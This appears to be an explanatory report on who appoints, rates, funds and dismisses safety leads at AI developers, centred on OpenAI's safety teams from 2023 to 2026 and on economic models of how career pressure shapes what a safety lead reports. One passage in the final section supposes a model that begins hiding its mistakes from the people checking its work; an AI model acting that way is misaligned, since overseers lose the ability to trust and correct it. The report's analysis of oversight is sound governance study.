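# Chief safety officers at AI developers: who appoints, rates, funds and dismisses them

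## What a safety lead does and who holds power over the post

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to find out what harm a new system could do and to prevent it. A safety lead is the most senior person at an AI developer whose main duty is the safety of its models, whatever their title. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

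A safety lead may conclude that a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) should stop, or that a finished model should not be released, while colleagues with revenue targets and competitors to beat want to go ahead. The safety lead is also an employee whom someone else in the company appointed. That person judges their work, sets their pay and budget, and can dismiss them. How much a safety lead can achieve depends a good deal on who holds these powers and how badly that person wants to release the model.

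### The work

A safety lead does most of the work before a model is released. At the end of 2025, OpenAI advertised a senior safety post under the title *Head of Preparedness*. The advertisement lists the main parts of the work as threat models, capability evaluations and mitigations. All three fall under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on model abilities that create new risks of severe harm.

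A threat model describes how a particular harm would happen, including who would attempt it, what stops them today, and which missing piece an AI model might supply. OpenAI asks its threat modellers to cover biological and cyber attacks, as well as dangers from the model itself, such as a loss of human control over it. A capability evaluation then tests whether the model can do the dangerous thing. To test whether it could attack a company's network, for example, testers might give it a practice network and count how often it gets in. Staff also carry out red teaming, in which they act as attackers and try to get the model to bypass its restrictions.

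According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the duties of the post include setting risk thresholds, which define in advance which results count as dangerous. When a result exceeds a threshold, the developer applies mitigations, or safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, or limit access to vetted customers. It can also watch for abuse after launch. OpenAI, for example, sought a data scientist for the same team to build monitoring that detects problems early.

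A safety lead also advises on releases. According to Kalinga TV's *$555,000 salary with equity*, which paraphrases the job advertisement, the head of preparedness makes sure that evaluation results "directly inform" launch decisions and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Informing a decision does not include the power to make it, so a launch can go ahead even after a safety lead delivers a thorough and alarming evaluation on time.

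Writing and management take up much of the rest of the job. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, says in NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Quits Over 'Broken Culture', Calls For Aviation-Like Safety* that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness only a small team but expected whoever held the post to get the whole company to adopt and carry out the framework, so much of the work is persuading people who answer to other managers.

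### The titles

Frontier developers use many titles for this work, which vary roughly with how much the holder covers. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems had the widest remit, and Johannes Heidecke held that title until July 2026. A month later, a spokesperson called Saachi Jain "our head of safety" in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

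Other posts centre on a single policy. The head of preparedness ran the Preparedness Framework from within OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation, one level down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer takes its title and duties from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer has a broader remit, covering fairness and privacy as well as severe harm. Some posts cover only part of safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists a head of ethics and a chief futurist among recent departures from OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* gives Robinson's title as Safety Transparency Lead.

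"Chief safety officer" seems to be outsiders' description of the role. No frontier developer appears to have announced a post of that name, though one could exist unannounced. The word "chief" in a title usually means that an executive reports directly to the chief executive, while "head of" does not. But the word is not a reliable guide, as the chief futurist's title shows.

A safety lead can also rank below an executive with broader duties. Since July 2026 OpenAI has had a vice president of research and safety, who ranks above the head of safety. On the definition above, the head of safety is still the safety lead, because the vice president's duties are only partly about safety. Safety roles can change within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported Scandinaro's appointment as head of preparedness in February 2026; by August, according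 to The Next Web, Scandinaro had moved to a narrower brief on AI systems that improve themselves.

### Boards, chief executives and managers

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, often around ten people who meet several times a year. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It can also approve or block the largest decisions. The chief executive runs the company day to day and appoints the other executives, such as the heads of research and finance. Those executives appoint managers, who hire and rate the staff. Boards usually delegate particular subjects to committees of a few directors, such as an audit committee or, at some AI developers, a safety committee.

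A board needs information from inside the company, but directors who hold no job there work for it part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, concludes that a board needs "an independent ally in the company" to oversee the executives at all. A safety lead is often poorly placed to be that ally, because the post is commonly two or three levels below the board and the people in between decide what information reaches the directors. Several AI developers also depart from the usual pattern of corporate governance, with a nonprofit in control, a trust that elects directors, or a founder who holds most of the votes.

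### The questions for each company

To show who holds power over a safety lead, this report applies the same seven questions to every company and every comparison with other industries.

- Who appoints the safety lead? The person who announces an appointment need not be the one who manages it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invited applications for head of preparedness in a social media post that Fortune (2025) quoted, and he announced the hire himself, although the post sat inside Safety Systems.
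- Who rates and pays them? A rating is the periodic judgement of someone's performance that feeds into pay, bonus, equity and promotion. Equity deserves attention, because shares gain value when the company does well. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness $555,000 a year plus equity, as Kalinga TV reported, so commercial success would enrich the holder too.
- Who sets their staff, money and computing power? Evaluations need the same scarce chips as training and products. A test that waits in a queue until after the launch date has no influence on the launch.
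- Who can dismiss them, and on what grounds? In most of the United States an employer can dismiss an employee for any reason that the law does not forbid, so any further dismissal protection has to come from a contract, a charter or a special rule. Reassignment belongs under this question as well. OpenAI did not dismiss Aleksander Madry, an earlier head of preparedness; it moved him in 2024 to work on AI reasoning, according to Fortune.
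- To whom do they report? The reporting line runs to the person or body to whom someone answers and who normally rates their work. Some posts have two, one to an executive and one to the board.
- What can they stop, and who can overrule them? A power to stop is the right to hold a training run or a release until a named person or body overrules the hold. Somebody can nearly always overrule. It matters whether that person has to do so openly and on the record, or can simply carry on.
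- Whom can they themselves hire, rate and dismiss? A safety lead whose evaluators owe their promotions to a product manager does not fully control the evaluations.

Policies and charters establish who has formal authority to appoint, rate, fund and dismiss a safety lead. Someone else can have real authority, meaning effective control over those decisions, so each case needs evidence of what people did as well as what the documents provide.

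### The three lines model

The three lines model is a standard way to divide responsibility for risk at banks, airlines and many other businesses. It separates the people who run a risky activity, those who oversee its risks, and the internal auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. Schuett works out who would fill each line at an AI company.

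Suppose a developer is about to release a model so good at biology that it might help someone make a dangerous virus. The first line of defense is the research team that built it. The team's leader removes hazardous texts from the training data, tests the model, trains it to refuse certain questions, and is responsible for the risk that remains. The executive in charge of research or product development is ultimately responsible for this line. Schuett advises against splitting that role between several executives, because people tend to take less responsibility when they share it.

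The second line both helps and challenges the first. For example, a risk team under a chief risk officer writes the testing rules and lends the researchers a biologist. After reading their results, the team asks for a new test because the researchers asked each dangerous question only once, whereas a determined person would rephrase it hundreds of times.

Internal auditors make up the third line. Months later, they check the records to see whether anyone answered the objection and whether the testing rules were adequate. They may also commission their own test. They are independent of management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee, while the first two lines are part of management and answer to the chief executive.

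Outside assessors are not part of any of the three lines. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors" in the company. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that no assessor can read the internal messaging system, and that assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In 2022 Schuett warned that outside auditors may lack context and that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them. He recommends using them to complement internal audit, not replace it.

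There is much better evidence that the model is popular than that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. A 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland found 88% adoption overall and 96% among financial institutions. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only the third line. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the fall in risk was not measured directly. Critics add that several layers of checking can lead everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with a problem. As of 2022, neither the large technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories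 seemed to have adopted the model, though the large companies did have internal auditors.

The three lines are more useful for describing a post than for proving that one design is safer. A safety lead does not fit neatly into any one of them. Schuett places a legal department in the first line if it is responsible for making the company comply, and in the second if it only advises and has no power to decide. By that test, OpenAI's head of preparedness had duties in both. Building safeguards is first-line work, and setting thresholds and testing against them is closer to the second, so the same person helps build the safeguards and then judges whether they are good enough. Schuett thought AI companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, since such teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

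Placing the safety lead under the head of research makes the difficulty worse. The head of research is at the top of the first line, and the second line exists to challenge how the first handles its risks, so the safety lead has to challenge the person who rates them and sets their budget. OpenAI moved this way in July 2026, when it merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, says that the vice president, Mia Glaese, answers to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. One weakness critics found in the model's record in banking was that second-line staff who were too close to the profit-seekers came to share their appetite for risk.

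There is still a serious case for placing the safety lead inside research. A separate safety department sees only what the research teams choose to show it, and may hear of a worrying result weeks after they do. The Next Web, otherwise critical of OpenAI's reorganisation, grants that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and that people outside the engineering teams may write assessments of models they barely know. A safety lead inside research will probably know more and know it sooner, but may not be able to use that knowledge against the wishes of their own superior.

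Even a chief risk officer outside research is not fully independent, because the officer is still part of management. Schuett therefore gives that officer two reporting lines, one to the chief executive and one to the board's risk committee. A safety lead inside research could have a similar second line to the board and use it to report bad news without going through the head of research, although the head of research would still write the lead's performance rating.

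## Why the power to rate and dismiss changes what a safety lead reports

A safety lead who can report directly to the board may still hesitate to do so if the head of research rates their performance. Economists have long studied how people, mostly managers, traders and company directors, report to someone who controls their career. Several of their models are relevant to safety leads, though none was written about AI developers. Such models can indicate the direction of a pressure but not how strong it is at a particular company.

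### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a superior and a subordinate facing several projects that look alike at first. The superior has the right to choose among them. Each person knows that at least one project would turn out very badly for them, so neither will choose blindly. Both can put effort into learning what the projects are worth; the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because their interests overlap enough to make the proposal better than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps the formal right to choose.

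A busy chief executive can end up settling far fewer decisions than a subordinate does. In an invented example, the chief executive learns enough to judge 20% of decisions (E = 0.2) and the subordinate learns enough to judge 70% (e = 0.7). The chief executive's own judgement then settles 20% of decisions, and the subordinate's settles 56%, which is (1 − E) × e. In the other 24%, neither knows enough, and they do nothing.

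At an AI developer, a launch has a date, and the product team wants to keep to it. If the chief executive does not understand the evaluation results, the launch may go ahead on the product team's recommendation. Knowing more than the chief executive therefore gives a safety lead real authority only if the model cannot be released until the lead approves it.

By the same reasoning, a safety lead who has the formal power to stop a project but gets all their information from the research team is in a weak position. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they weren't involved before they received it. Urgency makes this worse, because the superior in their model gives up checking and approves a project sooner when it has less time left to earn money. A safety lead who first sees an AI model in the week before its launch is in much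 the same position as those outside jury members.

Suppose next that the subordinate has information that would help the superior investigate. If the superior's investigation succeeds, she picks her own favourite project, which is worth to the subordinate only a fraction β of what their own favourite would be worth. If it fails, the subordinate gets their own favourite with probability e. Sharing therefore benefits the subordinate only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.7, a subordinate shares the information when the superior's choice would give them 90% of what they want, but not when it would give them 30%. A subordinate who holds the right to decide can share without this risk, because nobody can overrule them.

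Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision, but doing so is burdensome enough that she does it only when the stakes are high. A hold that the chief executive could lift only by going to the board, on the record, would work this way. The chief executive would probably let small holds stand and contest those that delay an important product.

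Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that the subordinate does not respond to pay. When they drop that assumption, the superior can raise the reward for profitable projects until the subordinate always recommends the project the superior prefers. That would suit an ordinary employer, but a safety lead's recommendation is useful to a board or to the public because it may differ from what the chief executive wants. A chief executive who sets the lead's pay and rating can make such differences rare.

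### Pay for work that is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how a bonus can do damage even when nobody wants a particular answer. In its model, an employee divides limited attention among several tasks so that a little more effort would earn the same in each. If the employer cannot measure one of the tasks, effort on it earns nothing, so any reward for another task draws attention away from it. For example, critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores expect teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills tested.

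The alternative is a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and, within that amount, will follow the employer's priorities. The employer gives up the extra effort a bonus would have produced. But if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, as with a builder whose attention to detail nobody can score, a fixed wage is better than one that rises with measured output, even if the builder does not mind risk.

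A manager can count the evaluations that finished before the launch date and the launches that the safety team supported, but not the accidents that a safety lead prevented. A harmless release looks the same whether the tests were thorough or the company was lucky. A lead rated on evaluations and launches has good reason to run the standard tests on time, but little reason to spend a month looking for a danger that nobody has listed.

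Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, with strong incentives only for the easy-to-measure ones. On that principle, one person would build safeguards to a deadline, and another, on a flat salary, would judge whether they were good enough. OpenAI's head of preparedness had both duties. Even when the jobs are separate, an evaluator can still trade care for speed, as workers often can within a single task.

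### When a veto stops working

In 2009, after heavy losses on credit markets, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar examined in *Financial Risk Management* when independent risk managers fail. In their model, a trader proposes one of two assets and a risk manager can refuse it. Both assets have the same average value, but the riskier one pays more when it succeeds. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she prefers the riskier asset. Before she chooses, evidence arrives about which asset will succeed. The risk manager approves a proposal if their own expected gain from it exceeds the cost of tying up the bank's capital, which varies. Independence works in the model because a trader who expects a refusal will propose the safer asset when the evidence favours it. It fails when she proposes the riskier asset regardless of the evidence.

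Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence favours the safer asset and is right 70% of the time, and that the chance of approval rises in proportion to the risk manager's expected gain. If the risk manager would earn the same from success with either asset, the safer one is 7/3 times as likely to be approved and 7/3 times as likely to succeed. The trader therefore proposes it unless she would earn more than about 5.4 times as much from success with the riskier one. If the risk manager would instead earn three times as much from success with the riskier asset, the trader's threshold drops to about 1.8. The risk manager has the same veto in both cases, but it deters the trader much less in the second.

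At an AI developer, the trader's counterpart is an executive who wants an early release, and the risk manager's is a safety lead who can stop it. A safety lead who holds equity shares in the upside. Landier and colleagues find that steeper rewards for the trader also weaken the veto, and that riskier assets do so even when the risk manager's pay is flat. If later AI models bring larger rewards for releasing first, a safety lead whose terms stay the same may have less effect on what colleagues propose.

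The trader can also offer something in return for an easy approval, such as a career on the trading side. A safety lead who hopes for a senior research post depends on the goodwill of people they may have to refuse. Landier and colleagues suggest charging a proposal more capital when the evidence is against it. A high enough charge always makes the trader heed the evidence, but the charge is hard to set well when the evidence is weak. A developer could do something similar by making a bad evaluation result automatically trigger a month of extra testing, so that the delay did not depend on the lead's willingness to insist on it.

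Competition limits how much protecting a safety lead can achieve. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race each other to trading opportunities, where time pressure makes risk management more expensive. Abandoning it can make sense for each firm even when doing so is inefficient for the group. The chief executive of an AI developer in a similar race may overrule even a well-protected safety lead.

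### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a safety lead finds a serious problem shortly before a release and can either hold the release or say nothing. They have $2m of unvested shares, which they would lose if dismissed. Only the chief executive can dismiss them, and they estimate a 30% chance of dismissal if they hold the release. Holding it therefore has an expected cost of 0.3 × $2m, or $0.6m. Saying nothing carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would cost them $4m in legal bills and lost earnings, an expected cost of $0.2m. Their expected loss is therefore $0.4m smaller if they say nothing.

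Now suppose the board must approve the dismissal, and the chance of dismissal falls to 5%. Holding costs $0.1m and silence still costs $0.2m, so holding is in the lead's own interest. The lead's evidence and character have not changed. The two choices cost the same when the chance of dismissal is 10%.

A bonus tied to releases can undo the protection. If the lead forfeits a $0.5m bonus by holding a release, the cost of a hold is back at $0.6m, and any bonus above $0.1m would make silence cheaper. A rating can have the same effect. Suppose there is no release bonus, but the chief executive still rates the lead. If a hold brings a 50% chance of a poor rating, which costs the lead $0.3m in pay and new shares, it adds $0.15m to the cost of holding, which is also above $0.1m.

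| Terms of the post | Expected cost of holding | Expected cost of silence | Self-interest favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone can dismiss | $0.6m | $0.2m | Silence |
| Board must approve dismissal | $0.1m | $0.2m | Holding |
| Board must approve dismissal, but the lead has a $0.5m release bonus | $0.6m | $0.2m | Silence |
| Board must approve dismissal, but the chief executive writes the rating | $0.25m | $0.2m | Silence |

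Ordinary equity works a little like a release bonus. If a hold lowered the company's value by 5%, the lead's unvested shares would lose about $0.1m, and the advantage of holding would almost disappear, even with the board's protection.

A company could also make silence cost the lead more by keeping a record of every test result and of the lead's advice, so that anyone investigating a later accident could see who had known what. If that raised the chance of a personally costly scandal from 5% to 15%, silence would cost the lead $0.6m, the same as holding does when the chief executive alone can dismiss the lead. These sums include harm to the public only through what it would cost the lead.

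A lead's silence is also hard for outsiders to notice. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that the count misses proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to lose. If a chief executive has never overruled the safety lead, the lead may be highly respected or may have stopped objecting.

### Conscience and resignation

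Conscience as well as money affects whether people report a danger. In the example, a lead who would give up more than $0.4m to avoid staying silent would hold the release even if the chief executive alone could dismiss them. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, and a sense of duty could count among the private benefits in Aghion and Tirole's model. A principled lead is less willing to stay silent and so needs less protection.

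Relying on the safety lead's conscience is still risky. Whoever appoints the lead can choose someone who rarely disagrees with them, and Aghion and Tirole note that superiors can bring subordinates' interests closer to their own through recruitment and career design. Conscience is also less dependable when a result is ambiguous, because the lead can call the risk moderate, or leave a further test until after the launch, without feeling that they have lied.

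A safety lead has some power because they can threaten to resign, and they lose nothing if the chief executive gives way. If the chief executive does not, the lead in the example loses the whole $2m. They would have to think the threat at least 90% likely to succeed before they could expect to lose less by making it than by staying silent. That may be realistic for someone who would be very hard to replace, or whose colleagues would also leave. But a lead can resign only once, and the company then loses someone who understood the problem. Aghion and Tirole argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to follow orders they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal. With that protection, a lead could refuse such orders without having to leave.

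### Independence and access to information

Colleagues may be more guarded around a safety lead who is protected from dismissal. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, study a similar problem between chief executives and boards. A board advises and monitors the chief executive, and it does both better when it knows more. The chief executive wants the advice but not the interference, so may tell an independent board less because it monitors more strictly.

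In the working-paper version, Adams and Ferreira (2005) show that the chief executive tells the board nothing once its independence passes a certain threshold. Sharing information gets the chief executive better advice, and the value of that advice does not depend on how independent the board is. But sharing also makes the board more likely to take over the decision, and this effect grows with independence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the advice is worth $2m to the chief executive and that losing control would cost them a net $20m. If sharing makes a friendly board 5 percentage points more likely to intervene, the expected cost is $1m, so the chief executive shares the information. If it makes a more independent board 15 points more likely to intervene, the expected cost is $3m, so the chief executive withholds it.

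A safety lead corresponds to the board in Adams and Ferreira's model, and the research team to the chief executive. Researchers who would like help with a puzzling result may hesitate to show it to someone who can stop their launch. The comparison is imperfect, because Adams and Ferreira assume that part-time directors may not know what information they need and so cannot penalise someone for withholding it. A lead with technical staff has a better idea of what is missing. Outsiders such as OpenAI's embedded assessors are closer to the directors in the model, because they cannot read the company's internal messages and might learn of a problem only after the launch.

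Shareholders can respond by choosing a friendlier board, which hears more from the chief executive and intervenes less. They can also split the work between an advisory board, to which the chief executive speaks freely, and a fully independent supervisory board. Adams and Ferreira find that the split is better when the chief executive is strongly attached to control. It works only if the advisers don't tell the supervisors what they hear, since otherwise the chief executive would be facing a single board again. An ordinary business might accept that its supervisors miss some poor investments as a result, but this secrecy would be much harder to defend if an adviser learned that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus and could not tell the person with the power to stop its release.

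A monitor with its own sources of information depends less on what others choose to share. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the more often a board learns the facts for itself, the fewer companies gain from having a friendly board. They warn that greater independence is not enough to improve governance without better access to information. A safety lead with such access would read training logs and raw test results directly, and would have enough computing power to run evaluations without asking the research team for it.

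## OpenAI's heads of safety, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2024, OpenAI had three safety groups, each with its own head. The Superalignment team studied how to control future systems far more capable than people. Safety Systems worked on the models OpenAI was building and selling, and Preparedness studied whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe. Nobody was clearly the safety lead for the whole company, though the head of Safety Systems came closest after OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024.

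| Post | Holder | Period | Who made the appointment | How the tenure ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Unclear | Both left OpenAI |
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Until July 2024 | Unclear | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until November 2024 | Unclear | Left and co-founded another company |
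| Head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Unclear | Moved to healthcare applications |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Late 2024 to July 2026 | Unclear | Left OpenAI |
| Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Sam Altman announced it | Moved to work on self-improving AI |
| Head of safety systems, at first as interim | Saachi Jain | Since July 2026 | Part of Mark Chen's reorganisation | Still in post in August 2026 |

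### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. Alignment means making an AI model behave as its developers intend. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, according to 莊's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI再失一名元老* (July 2026). OpenAI also promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to Stan's account of the company's later reorganisation.

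With a guaranteed share of the chips, Sutskever and Leike would not have had to compete with product teams for every experiment. But Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power it was due. It is unclear how much it did get. If Fortune was right, the people who allocated the chips had authority over the team's research, and even Sutskever, a co-founder, could not make them keep OpenAI's public promise.

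Leike resigned in May 2024. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reported that he said publicly a few days later that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that his complaint was about the company's conduct over several years rather than a particular launch. Sutskever left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years.

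Outsiders learned from Leike's resignation of a problem they could hardly have discovered themselves. It did not help the research of his team, which lost both its leaders and ceased to be a separate group. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety that month, though it is unclear whether the resignations influenced that decision. Leike went to work for Anthropic.

Many of his colleagues left as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that roughly 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought the others had given up individually, without coordinating. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that month. In October, Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned,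 partly because of limits on what he could publish, and OpenAI moved his team into other departments.

### The heads of preparedness

Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the preparedness team in its first months. OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024 without a public announcement. Obsolete, citing The Information, reported that this happened a few days before a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

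That is the opinion of one anonymous person. Formally, Madry was not alone, since Lilian Weng was head of safety systems at the time and both sat on the new board committee. But the remark suggests that at least some staff distinguished between having a safety title and being able to get one's way, and the employee found Madry's reassignment alarming for that reason.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, ran the team day to day. Candela left the post around March 2025. This became public about three weeks later, when he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications and was enjoying hands-on work after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in revising the Preparedness Framework and would probably keep some role in preparedness.

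OpenAI did not name a successor at that point. The spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken charge of all governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months. She did not hold the title of head of preparedness, but in the spring of 2025 she was doing the most important part of the job, which was deciding which safeguards were needed, based on the evaluation results. No one is known to have held the title for the rest of that year, and OpenAI advertised the post at the end of it.

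OpenAI intended the leaders of its Safety Advisory Group to serve one-year terms in rotation, to combine experience with fresh perspectives. A fixed term could protect a chair if nobody is allowed to cut it short. But a chair who expects to return to an ordinary team within a year has reason to stay on good terms with the managers there, like the risk manager in Landier and colleagues' model who hopes for a job on the trading side.

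Dividing the work among several teams also made it harder to see who was responsible. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures had been "very siloed", so that even staff could not tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. In the same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing models from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair. OpenAI had no head of preparedness at the time, who would have been the obvious person to object if testing time had shrunk that much.

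Altman filled the vacancy in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder reported that he called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with the new head on changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was little time. The post was inside Safety Systems, so Scandinaro presumably reported to that organisation's head, Johannes Heidecke, rather than to Altman. Altman's public support would still have helped, because people in other departments are more likely to cooperate with someone the chief executive has praised. However, such support depends on the chief executive's continued attention, and Scandinaro held the post for only about five months.

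None of the three heads of preparedness stayed for a full year, but senior people elsewhere in the company came and went just as fast. According to Fortune (2026), Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and left again five months later. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced her departure after eight months. The turnover in heads of preparedness is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI removes people who raise safety concerns. It probably weakened the post, though, because each new head had to win over the other departments again.

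### The reorganisation of July 2026

Lilian Weng left OpenAI in November 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded her as head of safety systems. His work covered alignment, preparedness evaluations and rule-based rewards, a training method that scores a model's answers against written rules. Stan gives his tenure as two years, but it was probably closer to twenty months, counting from Weng's departure.

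On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. Wired had seen a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reproduces the memo's main passages. Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, took the new post of vice president of research and safety, and all the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain, who already led some of those teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

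Chen gave two reasons. In the memo, he wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he said safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Heidecke's reasons for leaving are unclear. He told staff about his departure in the week of Wired's report, after the reorganisation. He may have objected to the reorganisation, lost his job because of it, or left for an unrelated reason. A source quoted by Axios described that summer's executive departures as an overdue clearing out of poor performers, but the group was mostly commercial executives, and the source may not have meant Heidecke.

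On 9 July, the day before Wired's story, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, published by the Taiwanese outlet DIGITIMES, that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. This was almost certainly Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, rather than Heidecke, who was due to leave at the end of the month, as aidatumpoint reported. According to 莊, Achiam announced on 8 July that his last day would be 24 July, and he had worked with OpenAI's head of global affairs on regulation, which fits the mention of policy.

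Achiam led the mission alignment team from September 2024 but was never head of safety. The team's task was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven members elsewhere in early 2026 and gave Achiam his new title. He said he had no particular reason for leaving and that the moment felt right.

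In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, after Heidecke left, with senior staff in other teams taking over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* notes that Altman had told employees to spend less time on "side quests" before the company's planned stock market listing. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

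The Next Web, which had published the story and then added the denial, notes that OpenAI did not dispute that the work had been divided by subject. The two accounts differ mainly over whether the people responsible for those subjects still make up a team. With Scandinaro moved to other work, OpenAI had in effect returned to the arrangement of spring 2025, when several teams shared the work and no one below the head of safety was responsible for all of it.

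OpenAI said in July that it was looking for a permanent head of safety systems. By mid-August its spokesperson had dropped "interim" from Jain's title. She may have been given the job permanently, or the wording may have been loose. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a permanent appointment since.

### Is safety better off inside research?

Chen's case for the merger is strongest for problems found during training, when developers can still change what a model learns. Suppose an evaluation halfway through a training run shows that the model has begun to hide its mistakes from the people checking its work. A safety lead in a separate department would have to convince the head of research that the problem justified a delay. Glaese runs both groups and could order a change to the training within days. She also knows the subject because she was head of alignment.

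She can also move staff and chips from research to safety without negotiating with another department. OpenAI publicly promised Superalignment's leaders computing power but, according to Fortune, did not provide it. A superior with authority over both the research and safety budgets might have helped them more than the promise did.

But Glaese can just as easily move people and chips the other way, and few outside her organisation would notice. Chen, who is responsible for research, presumably judges her on research as well as safety. Research is easier to measure than safety, so by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning Glaese is under pressure to favour it, however much she cares about safety.

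Jain's position is more exposed, since Glaese presumably rates her performance. While Jain was interim head, she may also have needed Glaese's support to keep the job. It is harder for an interim head to make unpopular decisions, since the company can replace them simply by choosing someone else for the permanent job.

Chen argued that faster training and shorter release cycles required closer coordination. His explanation can also support the other side, because these changes leave less time for tests. A safety lead will more often have to ask for a delay, and will be asking people with tighter deadlines. Coordination helps when both sides want the same thing and lack information, but not much when the safety lead wants to wait and the head of research does not.

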